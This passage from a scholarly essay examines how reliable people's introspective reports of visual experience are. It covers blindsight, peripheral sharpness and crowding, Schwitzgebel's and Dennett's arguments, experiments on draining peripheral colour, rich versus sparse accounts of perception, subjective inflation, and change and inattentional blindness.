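Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the same journal that caution explains some of the findings but not all of them together. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey had found in 1997 that, even after allowing for caution, the patient G.Y. was more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when saying whether he had seen anything. People with normal sight showed no such difference. Phillips answered that G.Y.'s standard for saying "yes" is unstable as well as strict, which would also lower the measured sensitivity. Michel and Lau accepted that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli, but held that awareness in blindsight is still far worse than performance would suggest.

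More recent work supports the point on which they agree. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness*, all eight patients with cerebral blindness reported seeing or sensing something in the blind region at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One of them was "confident about color but not shape". According to *The nature of blindsight*, patients' reports also change with the instructions, the stimulus and practice.

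Before Haun and colleagues map a patient's scotoma, they agree with the patient on what will count as a "yes". This is normally a target definite enough to point to, not a vague impression that something was there. A "no" under that rule is good evidence that the patient could not have pointed to the target, but weak evidence that she experienced nothing.

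## The report that the scene is sharp throughout

People with healthy eyes also see poorly over most of their measured visual field. Only the fovea gives them fine detail, yet many of them say that a desk or a landscape looks sharp over a wide area at once, even though they can take as long as they like to answer. Schwitzgebel rests much of his general case against introspection on this report.

### How fast sharpness falls

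The fovea covers so little that when someone looks at her own hand at arm's length, she sees most of it with the rest of the retina, as the philosopher Ned Block points out in *Seeing and Windows of Integration*. Stuart Anstis measured the loss of sharpness in 1974. People looked steadily at one point, and he found the smallest single letter that they could name at each distance from it. The letter had to grow with distance along a nearly straight line:

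height = 0.046 × E − 0.031

Both the height and *E*, the distance from the point of gaze, are in degrees. On a page 57 cm away, the smallest legible letter would therefore be 2 mm tall at 5°, 4.3 mm at 10° and 9 mm at 20°. (The line cannot hold at the centre of gaze, where it gives a height below zero.) A capital letter in a book is about 2.5 mm tall, so it should become illegible about 6 cm from the point of gaze, even with nothing around it.

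Letters in a book are surrounded by other letters, which makes them much harder to identify away from the fovea. Neighbouring shapes there interfere with one another, so a person can tell that something is there but not what it is. Vision scientists call this crowding. A rule of thumb named after the Dutch researcher Herman Bouma is that shapes interfere when their centres are closer together than about half their distance from the point of gaze, so letters 10 cm from that point would need to be about 5 cm apart. Printing the letters larger does not help unless it also spreads them out.

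### A card and a wall of portraits

Dennett's playing-card test shows how far from the point of gaze a person can identify things. She draws a card without looking at it and holds it out to one side at arm's length, out of sight. She then fixes her eyes on a point straight ahead and slowly swings the card inwards until she can tell its colour, then its suit and value. Most people are amazed at how far in the card has to come. They often cannot tell a jack from a queen even when the card is almost in front of them.

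Anstis's figures suggest that the size of the print is not the main obstacle. The letter in the corner of a card is nearly a centimetre tall, and at arm's length a person should be able to name it 15° or more from the point of gaze if it stood alone. But the suit symbol sits about a centimetre below it, which is less than 1° at that distance. By Bouma's rule the two should start to interfere only about 2° out. (Crowding is weaker between shapes that stand one above the other when the card comes in from the side, so the true figure may be nearer 4°.)

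Before trying the test, one person guessed that the clear part of his view was a circle five or six inches wide. Afterwards he estimated less than one inch. He concluded that when he thought he saw the whole card clearly, he was seeing a small part of it, remembering the other parts from a moment before, and finding nothing in his blurrier outer vision to contradict the memory.

Dennett's other example, in *Consciousness Explained*, is a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A visitor sees almost at once that the portraits are all the same, though she has looked directly at only a few of them and her vision elsewhere is too coarse to tell a portrait from a blob of roughly the same shape. She reports a wall of identical portraits, not a few sharp ones among blobs.

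Dennett explains this the same way he explained the blind spot, by saying that the brain concludes that the portraits are all the same without drawing each one. The visitor is right that they are all the same, but if she thinks she has checked every portrait, she is wrong about her abilities, because somebody could have altered a face in the far corner without her noticing. It is harder to say whether she is wrong that the whole wall looks sharp to her.

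### The wide report and the narrow report

The card test alone cannot settle that question because it measures an ability. Schwitzgebel therefore relies on what people say before and after they learn to examine their peripheral vision.

He asks people to look around and consider their visual experience. Most agree that it has a clear centre and a hazier edge. He then asks how wide the clear part is. Is it 30° across? Does about a square foot of the desk appear in sharp detail at any one moment? Most people accept something like this. A square foot at 57 cm is about 30° wide, and a patch 2° across would cover about a three-hundredth of it.

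Next he teaches them to attend to one place while looking at another. They can do this by holding their eyes still and thinking about how things look off to the side, but he prefers a harder exercise in which the eyes keep moving. The person lets her eyes wander over the cover of a book while thinking about parts of the cover that she is not looking at. Most people who try this conclude that the clear area is tiny and darts about over an indistinct background, and that they were wrong before.

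The argument can be set out like this:

1. Without preparation, many people give the wide report, that a large and stable area looks sharp at once.
2. After practice, most of the same people give the narrow report, that only a small and moving area does.
3. They arrive at both reports calmly and sincerely, by whatever process people normally use to judge their own experience.
4. Their experience does not differ between the two occasions in a way that would make both reports true.
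5. So at least one report is false, and by a wide margin.

This argument compares one report with another. Unlike the argument from the blind spot, it does not depend on a premise about what experience must be like where the eye sends little or no information.

Schwitzgebel thinks the wide report is the false one, but his argument does not depend on this. If experience really is sharp over a wide area, then he, most of the people he has talked to and a good number of philosophers and psychologists have looked carefully at their own experience and got it badly wrong. That would also show that careful introspection can fail over something large and constantly present, so the argument "can triumph in partial defeat".

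The conclusion concerns only one feature of experience. Schwitzgebel's general pessimism also rests on other cases, such as emotions, mental images and the felt character of thought. He allows that some judgements are about as safe as any can be, and he finds it hard to see how someone looking straight at a bright red object in good light could be wrong that she is experiencing red.

Step 2 is the weakest part of the evidence because Schwitzgebel gives no counts and the people had just heard from a philosopher who believes the narrow report. Still, many readers can repeat the exercise alone with a book, and one person revised his estimate from six inches to one without anyone supervising him.

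### Why people would get it wrong

Schwitzgebel's main explanation is that people check their experience by moving their eyes. A woman who wonders whether the stapler on her desk looks clear will look at it, and it then looks clear. The same happens with the pen and the wood grain, so she concludes that they all look clear at once. A child makes the same mistake if he concludes that the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door.

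People may also think of seeing as like having a photograph, which can be sharp from edge to edge. Or they may work out what their experience must be like from what they know about the world. Schwitzgebel suspects that when he describes the taste of a burrito as "cheesy", he is partly inferring this from knowing that it contains cheese. Similarly, someone who knows that every object on her desk has a crisp outline may conclude that every object looks crisp. The psychologist Edward Titchener, who trained observers around 1900, thought beginners did this constantly and warned them against it.

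### Perhaps both reports are true

The most common objection Schwitzgebel hears is aimed at step 4: people's experiences may differ, or may change when they examine them.

Jakob Hohwy argued in 2011 that experience varies more than the accuracy of introspection does. He relied on predictive coding, a theory in which experience depends on expectations and attention as well as on the eye. Introspecting changes both expectations and attention, so if he is right, the woman who examines the edge of her view really does begin to see it differently.

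Schwitzgebel also argues that if introspection changed experience, people should agree better when they describe an experience just after it happens, before introspection can interfere; they don't. Russell Hurlburt, who has also raised the objection that people differ, gives participants a beeper that sounds at random and interviews them about the moment before it went off. Schwitzgebel counts this method's results among those that diverge widely.

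Schwitzgebel proposes settling the matter case by case, by looking for differences in the brain or in behaviour that go with the differences in report. He has tried this with dreams. Around 1950 Americans commonly said that they dreamed in black and white, and later they said that they dreamed in colour. If the dreams themselves had changed, people should have started using more colour words to describe them, but the rate was the same in both periods. A comparable test for clarity would compare how well people who report a wide clear area and people who report a narrow one identify things away from the point of gaze while introspecting. He expects the two groups to do equally well.

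The philosopher Mike Jacovides has suggested a possible difference. He thinks that people who give the narrow report stare straight ahead when they examine their experience, and that nobody can get the feeling of a tiny clear centre while their eyes dart about. Eye-tracking could test this. Schwitzgebel agreed that people should ideally report while their eyes move naturally, but this is difficult to arrange. The best he could do was let his eyes wander while avoiding the area around a detail he was attending to, and that detail still seemed unclear to him.

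Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, draws a different conclusion from eye movements. Vision combines several glances a second into one scene, much as it turns the frames of a film into motion and a whirling flame into a ring of fire. We do not say that a person who sees the ring is mistaken. Ramm argues that the report of a scene sharp throughout is correct if it describes what it is like to look around, and that people would be wrong only if they meant their view with the gaze held still.

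That seems a fair account of what many people mean. But Schwitzgebel asks what appears sharp at any one moment, and those who take back the wide report evidently understood the question that way, or they would have had nothing to take back. His exercise with the book also lets the eyes move.

### Clear in what sense?

Jason Ford has objected that people confuse attention with clarity. They may call something clear because they are attending to it, and dim or indistinct because they are attending elsewhere. Schwitzgebel designed his exercises to separate the two by having people attend to a place they are not looking at. If attending to that place made it clear, nobody would give the narrow report. Experiments have also shown that attention sharpens vision at the place attended to, so any bias from the exercises should make outer vision seem clearer than usual.

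I think another ambiguity weakens the argument more. "Clear" can mean that a person can make out fine detail, or that nothing looks blurred. A line too fine for the outer retina to register goes unseen there instead of looking smudged. Susan Galvin and colleagues found in 1997 that when people matched a blurred edge off to the side with an edge they looked at directly, they chose one sharper than the edge off to the side. So the outer parts of a view can look less blurred than they should, even though people can make out little detail there.

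A woman might first say that her desk looks sharp all over, meaning that none of it looks blurred, and later say that only a small part is clear, meaning that she can read only that part. She has not contradicted herself. Schwitzgebel requires a real disagreement, not a subtlety of language. When a reader objected that the card was an arbitrary standard, he made the question more precise by asking how wide an area you experience with the clarity that would normally let you make out the suit and value of a card at arm's length. This question leaves little room for the ambiguity in the desk example, and a person who answers "30 degrees" has probably made a mistake. But nobody knows how many of the people who gave the wide report were answering that question.

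### Patterns that spread from the centre

The uniformity illusion is close to a laboratory version of Dennett's wallpaper, except that the outer items really are different from the central ones. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes the original experiment, by Otten and colleagues in 2017. Participants stared at the middle of a display in which the central items differed from the outer ones in shape, tilt, brightness, motion, texture or identity. They were asked to press a button when the whole display looked uniform. After a while, the outer items appeared to match the central ones.

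Otten's result gives some support to the wide report. If detail from the centre of gaze can come to appear further out, a person's experience of the outer visual field may be richer than the signals from that part of the eye. An opponent can reply that the participants only came to judge the display uniform, as the visitor judges that the wall is covered in Marilyns.

Suárez-Pinilla, Seth and Roseboom (2018), in *The Illusion of Uniformity Does Not Depend on the Primary Visual Cortex*, used the tilt aftereffect, as researchers had done at the blind spot, to test for the illusion without relying on what people said about the display. People stared at small striped patches whose tilt differed between the centre and the surround, until the tilt looked uniform. The researchers then removed the pattern and asked about the tilt of a single patch away from the centre. The aftereffect matched the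 actual tilt of the earlier patches, even in people who had reported the illusion for a long time. It also matched the actual tilt when the pattern really was uniform.

So part of the visual system still registered the true tilt while people reported a different one. Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues conclude that the illusion arises at a later stage than V1. This makes it unlikely that the illusion works by supplying early vision with the missing detail. It does not establish whether the outer patches looked tilted in the false direction, because an early stage may have no direct bearing on how things look.

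The illusion also needs a steady stare, which people seldom keep up in ordinary life, and some patterns do not spread. In the honeycomb illusion, which *The Role of Uniform Textures in Making Texture Elements Visible* discusses, a regular grid of hexagons has small lines at every corner. People see the lines only near the point of gaze, however long they look and wherever they move their eyes, even though they know from looking around that the lines are everywhere.

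The honeycomb is evidence against the idea that people fill in the rest of a scene from memory of earlier glances. It also shows that naive observers can notice a loss of detail away from the gaze without training, if the display makes the loss obvious. The loss is easier to miss in a view of a desk or a landscape, which has no regular pattern to break off.

### Scrambled pictures that look the same

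Another way to find out how much outer detail matters is to destroy it and see whether anyone notices, as Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli did in 2011. They divided photographs into overlapping regions that grew larger with distance from the point of gaze, and described each region by a set of statistics, such as its contrast at each tilt. A computer then turned random noise into new pictures with the same statistics. These pictures resembled the photograph near the centre, but further out they contained jumbled scraps of it in which objects were unrecognisable.

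People who kept their gaze on the centre could not tell two such pictures apart when each region was about half as wide as its distance from the point of gaze, the same proportion as in Bouma's rule for crowding. Thomas Wallis and colleagues (2019) later showed that this result depends on comparing two scrambled pictures. People could often tell a scrambled picture from the original photograph unless the regions were much smaller.

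Someone who cannot tell apart two pictures whose outer parts differ in every detail is wrong to think that she takes in those details at a glance. As with the card, whether her experience lacks detail is a separate question, because she might experience detail that matches nothing in the picture. People looking at the centre of the scrambled pictures do not describe them as blurred, which again suggests that a scene can look unblurred to people who cannot make out much of it.

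Andrew Haun (2021) addressed this point with a model of human vision. He used what is known about sensitivity across the visual field to estimate how much of the sharpness and colour in photographs of natural scenes should be visible at various distances from the point of gaze. He concluded that edges can look sharp far into outer vision, so it is not very puzzling that people say they do. A model of this kind shows which signals are available, but inferring how a scene looks from those signals requires a further assumption. Still, the model removes one reason for thinking that the wide report must be false, which is that the eye could not support it.

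Haun had argued earlier, with Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, that experience is rich and that experiments make it seem sparse by giving people poor ways to report it. According to the *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, their opponents hold that perception summarises a scene and that people mistake the summary for a detailed picture. If experience is rich, nobody needs to explain why people mistakenly think it is, but Haun and his co-authors still have to explain why so many people withdraw the report that the scene is sharp throughout once they have practised.

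### Is seeing any better?

Schwitzgebel's broadest claim is that people know the things around them better than they know their experience of those things. In a review of his 2011 book, Sebastian Watzl and Wayne Wu replied that he had compared dissimilar cases. We judge the colours of a drifting soap bubble badly, but we don't conclude that eyesight in general is unreliable. They hypothesise that judgements about anything become unstable when a person cannot keep her attention on it. On this view, people misjudge the width of the clear area because they have not attended to the right places, and they can soon correct the mistake by fixing their eyes on one word and attending to the words around it.

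Ramm develops a similar view in more detail. He notes that "unreliable" could mean that people have a faulty process for judging their experience, or only that they make more mistakes about experience than about objects. He rejects the first claim and leaves the second open. He argues that most of the errors come from limits on attention, short-term memory and concepts that also affect judgements about the world. People who give the wide report have failed to attend to part of their view, just as people counting passes in a ball game can miss a gorilla walking through it because they are not attending to that part of the scene.

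Schwitzgebel can accept much of this. A tomato keeps still while someone examines it, and his experience of the tomato changes with every blink, eye movement and shift of attention. If experience is usually more like the soap bubble than the tomato, people will usually judge it worse, whatever process they use. Ramm doubts that experience is so unstable, since his own experience of desks and trees seems steady to him. (That is itself an introspective report, of the kind in dispute.)

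Mistakes about tomatoes also get corrected, as mistakes about experience seldom do.

### Evidence that people do not use

Smithies (2013), in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants Schwitzgebel that people often misjudge their experience, but denies that this puts introspection on a par with sight. His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of error. A brute error is a false belief formed for a good reason, as when someone sees a convincing illusion and her experience misrepresents the world. A person makes a basing error when she has good evidence but fails to follow it.

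Smithies gives the example of a cruel initiation in which somebody threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube. For a moment you think that you feel burning heat. You are wrong, because your sensation was cold, and it gave you every reason to believe that it was cold. Smithies holds that a person has introspective justification to believe that she has a certain experience if and only if she has it. So an experience can never give her a good reason for a false belief about itself, although an illusion can give her a good reason for a false belief about the world.

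On this view, if the woman sees the desk sharply only in the middle, she has had excellent evidence of that all along and has not used it. Schwitzgebel objects that, in a hard dispute about experience, whichever side is right would then have the better justification, even if both sides have examined their experience equally carefully and neither can point to anything the other has missed. Smithies replies that ideal standards of justification differ from ordinary ones, which allow for human limits. By ordinary standards, people who cannot settle such a dispute may do best to withhold judgement.

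Smithies's account is consistent, and it preserves something of the old idea that people have a special relation to their own minds. But it does not make any particular report more trustworthy. An experimenter who hears "the whole desk looks sharp" wants to know whether the speaker used her evidence, and Smithies accepts that people often do not. His conclusion also depends on rejecting the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. On that theory, people who introspect poorly would also have poor justification for their beliefs about their own experience.

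### Can practice help?

If the errors come from inattention and missing concepts, people should be able to learn to avoid them, and Ramm thinks that in principle they can. Expert wine tasters are better than novices at picking the odd glass out of three, and in one experiment people got better with practice at judging how vivid their mental images were. He considers a report trustworthy when the experience is stable and intense, and the person attends to it closely and has the right concepts to describe it.

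He also notices that Schwitzgebel and Dennett themselves use a kind of training. They teach people to keep their eyes in one place and their attention in another, and treat what people say afterwards as an improvement. If it is an improvement, introspection can correct its own mistakes, at least about clarity. Schwitzgebel says that people "really do discover" the narrow centre, but in 2011 he saw no robust scientific support for the hope that training could protect people from error in general.

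A wine taster's answer can be checked because someone knows which glass is the odd one. The imagery experiment also had an outside check, since the images people formed affected what they saw next. A teacher who trains people to notice how narrow the clear area is has no such check and can only tell them what they ought to find. If they come to agree, it may be because they have learned to see their experience accurately or because they have learned the theory.

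Recent work on confidence suggests a better test. Because every trial had a correct answer, Men and Schütz could show that people in near darkness trusted the wrong part of their view. Trained and untrained people could take the same kind of test, judging small details at several distances from the point of gaze and rating how clear each one looked. If training brought people's ratings closer to how often they were right, that would be some evidence that it had made their reports more accurate. It would not be decisive, since trained people may only have learned how good their eyesight is at each distance.

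## The report that the scene is coloured throughout

Dennett's playing-card test gives odder results for colour than for sharpness. Early in 2026 a writer tried it in front of a mirror, watching the reflection of his own eyes while he brought a card in from the side. On his first try, the card seemed obviously black well before he could read the number, but when he glanced down at it, it was red. On his second try he felt, less confidently, that the card was red, and it was black. Later he found a position where he could see the card wiggle and make out its marks, but the marks did not seem to be either colour, even though his whole view still seemed to be in full colour.

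He could not find a description of his experience that let him be right about it. If the marks looked red or black, he had failed to recognise this, since they seemed to him to be neither. If they looked no particular colour, his view was not in full colour, although it still seemed to be. Either way, his mistake seems to be about his experience, unlike the mistake of calling a red card black, which is about the world.

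### How far out the eye sees colour

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) note in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* that the outer retina has roughly 4,000 cones per square millimetre, and they reject the common view that nobody sees colour there because it has hardly any cones. According to the vision scientist Christopher Tyler, the central 5° of the retina holds only about one per cent of the eye's five million cones.

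What the outer retina lacks is precision, and it lacks precision for colour more than for light and dark. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, gives a standard rule for the finest stripes that people can make out at a distance *E* from the point of gaze:

stripes per degree at *E* = stripes per degree at the centre × E₂ / (*E* + E₂)

E₂ is the distance from the centre of gaze at which the finest stripes people can see are half as fine as at the centre. Haun set it at 6.22° for light and dark stripes and 1.82° for red and green ones, to fit measurements of people's sight. These values imply that at 20° the finest light and dark stripes people can see are about a quarter as fine as at the centre, and the finest red and green ones about a twelfth.

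This may explain the confident mistake. The hearts or diamonds on a card are small, so at some distance from the gaze they register as dark marks on white without registering as red. A dark mark with no hue looks black, or close to it. The writer may therefore have described his experience correctly when he called the card black, and been wrong only about the card. (His hesitant second answer sounds more like a guess.)

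The rest of his puzzle depends on what "full colour" means. It could mean that every mark in view has a definite hue, which the card shows is false. It could also mean that no large part of the view looks grey, which may well be true even when the marks on a card have no hue. Similarly, a colour television signal carries colour in less detail than brightness, and viewers do not complain that the picture is partly colourless.

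When experimenters enlarge a patch to compensate for the smaller area of visual cortex that serves the outer field, people see its colour nearly as well there as at the centre. The philosopher Nico Orlandi replied, in the *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya*, that objects do not grow when they move to the side, so we can learn little about ordinary sight from this result. Haun and his co-authors answered that natural scenes contain patches of colour at every size. Large patches, such as a wall or a lawn, suit the outer retina as well as small ones, such as a berry, suit the fovea.

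Haun tested this by running his model on a hundred colourful photographs. The vividness of the visible colours hardly changed with distance from the point of gaze, out to 31°. The variety of hues rose or fell slightly with distance, depending on the size of the region he sampled. So the eye can supply colour over a wide area, but whether people perceive it is a separate question.

### Draining the colour from a scene

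Cohen and colleagues put 160 people into virtual reality headsets that showed filmed scenes all around them, such as a symphony rehearsal or dancers performing in a street. Each person looked around five scenes for 20 seconds each, with no task except to explore, while a tracker in the headset followed their gaze. The first four scenes stayed in colour. Seven seconds into the fifth, the computer began to remove the colour from the outer part of the view, which took five seconds. For the last eight seconds, the scene was grey except for a disk of colour that moved with the person's eyes.

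Colour was full within 4° of the point of gaze and faded steadily to none at a limit that differed between four groups of 40 participants. The experimenter asked four questions afterwards, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether the colours had been different. The participants then went back into the scene, and the experimenter switched the outer colour on and off and asked whether they had noticed the missing colour before. Cohen and colleagues counted people as unaware only if they answered no to every question. The table gives the share of the view for a headset display of about 90° by 100°.

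| Colour gone beyond | Share of the view with any colour | People who noticed | People who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | about 3% | 70% | 30% |
| 17.5° | about 11% | 50% | 50% |
| 25° | about 22% | 35% | 65% |
| 32.5° | about 37% | 17% | 83% |

Most people noticed when nearly everything but the centre turned grey, but half missed the change when the disk left in colour was 35° across, which is 35 cm at arm's length. Their eyes could detect the grey, because every participant saw it clearly once the experimenter pointed it out, and those who had missed it were astonished.

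In a second experiment, twenty people knew what to look for and pressed a button whenever the outer colour disappeared. They detected the loss about half the time when the colour ended at 37.5°. Cohen and colleagues conclude that even people looking for a lack of colour can miss it in most of their visual world. This overstates the result, because the display ended at about 45° to either side, so only a ring at its edge was wholly grey. Most of what people missed was a gradual thinning of colour. The comparison between the two experiments is better supported, and it shows that attention matters a great deal.

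Cohen had already found something similar with single glances, in a 2020 study with Jordan Rubenstein. People looked at colour pictures 26° square, each for about 0.28 seconds, and said whether there was a face in the middle. In the eleventh picture, only a disk of 4° radius, about 7 per cent of the area, kept its colour. A column from the Japanese Psychological Association (2021) reports that about seven in ten people failed to notice the missing colour, even after persistent questioning. Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* describes other versions in which the outer colours were wrong instead of missing, such as a red swimming pool or blue trees, and many people missed that too.

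*Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* reviews earlier work in which search times and eye movements changed when experimenters removed colour from the outer visual field while people searched photographs for an object. So the visual system uses colour from the outer field to choose where to look, even though people often fail to notice when it is missing.

The people in the headsets said only that they had noticed nothing odd. Before the reveal, nobody asked them whether the scene had looked coloured out to its edges, so their reports do not show that they wrongly believed they were having a colourful experience. They may have experienced a grey scene without noticing, experienced colours that their brains supplied, or experienced no definite colour at the edges. Cohen and colleagues accept that questions asked afterwards may not distinguish people who never experienced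 the grey from people who forgot it or could not access it. They think forgetting is unlikely, because it would be surprising for someone to see the colour leave 95 per cent of the world and immediately forget it.

### A summary or a full scene

The sparse view is one explanation of why people miss so much. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, argue that at any moment people see a few attended things in detail and the rest as a summary. The summary consists of ensemble statistics, such as the average size, tilt or density of a group of objects. People know they can get the detail by looking, and they mistake this for already having it.

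Their evidence includes an experiment by Timothy Brady and Joshua Tenenbaum (2013), in which people saw two grids of 25 coloured dots and said whether the grids were the same. People performed as if they had seen four or five dots when the change preserved certain overall statistics of the grid, and almost all of the dots when it altered those statistics. Jackson, Nielsen and colleagues (2017), a group that includes Cohen, describe perception on this view as less rich than people believe but richer than theories of attention and short-term memory imply.

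The headset results do not fit this view neatly. Draining the colour from most of a scene greatly changes its overall statistics, so people who take in a summary ought to notice. Cohen can reply that summaries also need some attention, but this is disputed. In one experiment, people who were memorising some of the letters in a display could also judge how varied the letters' colours were, apparently without doing worse at the memory task. Some researchers inferred that people experience colours they are not attending to. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* presents evidence that such judgements do take attention, which supports Cohen's reply.

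On the rich view, people who describe a colourful, detailed scene are right about their experience, and experiments miss most of it. Haun, Tononi and colleagues (2017), in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?*, give an example. In a well-known study from 1960, George Sperling flashed twelve letters and found that people could name three or four. But the same people could have said that there were black marks in rows and columns on a bright background, and that there was no Bernese mountain dog. Nobody asked. (Ian Phillips objected in the symposium that Sperling is a strange target, since his study is the classic argument that people see *more* than they can report.)

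At the 15th Asia-Pacific Conference on Vision in 2019, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues described an experiment in which they showed people photographs for 133 milliseconds each and then asked whether each of more than 640 words fitted the picture. They estimated that people could express at least 35 times as much as in traditional experiments. However, someone who has grasped only that the picture shows a beach can correctly answer that "sand" and "sea" fit and "snowplough" does not. Cristian Giron, Hakwan Lau and J. D. Knotts had already raised this sort of difficulty, asking how to distinguish a long description of a summary from a description of detail.

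Haun and his co-authors also find the summary hard to imagine as an experience. In their view, a person looking at 25 dots sees 25 dots, each with its own colour, and not four dots plus a statistical feeling that there are more. This is a fair challenge, although it relies on the kind of introspective report that proponents of the sparse view distrust.

Summaries and richness may be compatible. Rosenholtz (2017), in *What Modern Vision Science Reveals About the Awareness Puzzle*, explains both the impression of richness and the failures with a single account. She argues that vision encodes summary statistics, and that people are limited in the decisions they can make with them. A summary can hold a great deal if its statistics are numerous enough and cover the whole visual field.

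The headset results are also a problem for the rich view. If people experience in detail whatever their eyes register, then those who missed the grey had a mostly grey experience. If asked at the time, many would presumably have said that everything looked coloured, and they would have been wrong about their experience, which is a conclusion the rich view was supposed to avoid. The alternative is that the outer scene did look coloured to them. Haun allows for this possibility in discussing an earlier experiment by Benjamin Balas and Pawan Sinha, in which people judged briefly shown pictures to be in full colour although large parts were grey. If those parts really came to look coloured, he writes, it is "a proper visual illusion". In that case, people were wrong about the picture but right about how it looked to them.

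Supporters of the rich view still defend it, most recently Haun and Tononi (2025) in *The unfathomable richness of seeing*. *An embarrassment of richnesses* offers a more modest defence, arguing only that the evidence from failures to notice is consistent with what people find when they introspect. That seems right, because not noticing grey is compatible with nearly any account of what the person was experiencing.

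### A laxer standard for "seen"

Lau and his colleagues have a third explanation, called subjective inflation. They argue that the signals from the outer visual field are poor and that the brain need not fill them in with detail. The scene seems richer than the signals could make it because people overestimate how good the signals are. Lau argues that everyone sets too lax a standard for saying that they see something at the edges of their view, whereas Phillips argued that patients with blindsight set too strict a standard for saying that they see something at all.

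Suppose, as in the blindsight example, that a faint tinge of colour raises an internal signal by one unit, with a random spread of one unit. Someone who reports colour whenever the signal exceeds one unit will do so for 50 per cent of tinged patches and 16 per cent of grey ones. If she lowers her threshold to half a unit, the figures rise to 69 and 31 per cent. She has become no better at telling tinged patches from grey ones, but she reports colour much more often.

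*Deflating inflation* (Abid 2019) reviews the main evidence. Guillermo Solovey, Lau and a colleague asked people to detect patterns at the centre of gaze or out to the side, and raised the contrast at the side until people could detect the two equally well. People said "yes" more often for the side, whether or not a pattern was there, and kept doing so when told after every trial whether they had been right. A simulated driving study found that people also applied a lax standard when judging the colour of pedestrians' clothes away from the focus of their attention. In another experiment, people rated unattended gratings as more visible than attended ones, again with accuracy matched.

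Abid accepts the results but doubts that they are about how things look. A lax standard might make things in peripheral vision look more vivid, or might only make people more inclined to believe that something is there. Resistance to correction does not settle which, since superstitions also resist correction. People may also feel sure about what is in peripheral vision because in daily life they can glance over and check. Abid argues that Lau assumes the link he needs between confidence and experience.

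Haun and his co-authors raise a different problem. A lax standard matters when signals are weak, as in the example, but the colours of an ordinary scene are far too strong to be mistaken for noise. If the signal rose by eight units instead of one, a small shift in the standard would make almost no difference.

*How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a later experiment in which people judged the tilt of one pattern at the centre of gaze and another 30° out, then said which answer they trusted more. When they were equally accurate at both, they trusted the central one more. When they had to recognise whole scenes, such as a beach or a forest, they trusted outer vision more. The review suggests that inflation may apply mainly to the parts of a view that people are not attending to. That would fit the headset results, since people were not attending to most of the scene, but it would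 mean that inflation explains less about the places people do examine.

### What would tell them apart

All of these accounts are consistent with more people missing more grey, so showing that this happens will not decide among them. A better test would stop people who had missed the grey and immediately ask them about a single place. For example, the headset could go blank while a lawn at the side is grey, an arrow could mark where the lawn was, and the person could adjust a patch until it matched how the lawn had looked.

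If experience is rich and follows what the eye registers, people should tend to choose grey even though they noticed nothing odd, and they should do worse if the arrow comes a second or two late. If they have only a summary, their choice should follow the colours of the scene as a whole, and they should not notice if two outer objects swap colours. Inflation predicts that people will answer "it was coloured" too often, for both grey and coloured places. The excess should be larger at the side than at the centre, even after the experimenters have made the two places equally easy to judge.

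People might also choose green because they know lawns are green. There is some evidence that such knowledge affects the colours people see away from the centre of gaze. Anna Metzger and colleagues (2026) had people adjust pictures of familiar objects until they looked grey. A banana has to be slightly blue to look grey, and such shifts were larger 10° from the centre of gaze than at the centre. If the lawn looked green for this reason, people's reports of a coloured scene would accurately describe their experience, whatever was on the screen.

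But people might equally match the patch to green because they remember that lawns are green, even if the grey one never looked green to them. Testing for an after-effect might distinguish these explanations. In a 2026 study, Marte Otten and colleagues ran a similar test using the uniformity illusion. Once the outer part of a display seemed to have taken on the colour of the centre, the experimenters changed the centre to the outer part's real colour. The whole display was now uniform, but many people still saw the outer part in the illusory colour for several seconds. This is not conclusive, because a mere belief about colour could also persist. The evidence would be stronger if a grey lawn that people had taken for green left the same after-effect as a green one.

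## Missed changes and missed objects

Many people wearing Michael Cohen's headsets didn't notice when the scene lost most of its colour, even though they could look wherever they liked. They had no reason to check for it. Psychologists have studied such failures for half a century under two names. Change blindness is a failure to notice that something in view has changed. Inattentional blindness is a failure to report an unexpected object while attending to something else. Both surprise nearly everyone who hears of them, and some researchers have taken this surprise as a sign that ordinary people have a false idea of their own visual experience.

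### Two founding experiments

The standard demonstration of change blindness uses a flickering picture. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1996), in *To See Or Not To See*, took photographs of ordinary scenes and made a second version of each with an object removed, recoloured or moved. The two versions alternated, each shown for 240 milliseconds, with a blank screen for 80 milliseconds in between. People spot the change easily without the blank, but with it they can search for a long time even when the change is large. One large change took people more than 40 alternations on average, or at least twelve seconds, although they knew that something was changing.

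In the full paper, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) reported that people found the changes much faster when given a verbal hint, so the changes were not too faint to see. The explanation is that a change normally causes a brief flicker at one place, which draws attention there. The blank makes the whole screen flicker at once, so no place stands out, and people have to search the scene bit by bit.

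People can miss a change even without a blank between the pictures. Kevin O'Regan and his colleagues also scattered small blotches, like mud on a windscreen, over a picture at the moment of the change. People still tended to miss the change, although no blotch covered the changing object. Other experimenters make the change during a saccade or a blink. In one such study, two people in a photograph exchanged heads while the viewers' eyes were moving, and half the viewers did not notice. In 1998 Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin briefly interrupted people in conversation and replaced their partner with somebody else. Half the people failed to notice.

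Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen first demonstrated inattentional blindness in 1975. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes how they overlaid three transparent films, two of people passing basketballs and one of a woman with an umbrella walking across the screen. Of the participants counting one team's passes, 79 per cent missed the woman. Simons and Christopher Chabris later had either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walk through a ball game, and people missed the unexpected figure 46 per cent of the time.

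People also miss obvious objects when they are not watching films of ball games. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop with a gun in plain view on the car's dashboard. About 58 per cent of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice the gun.

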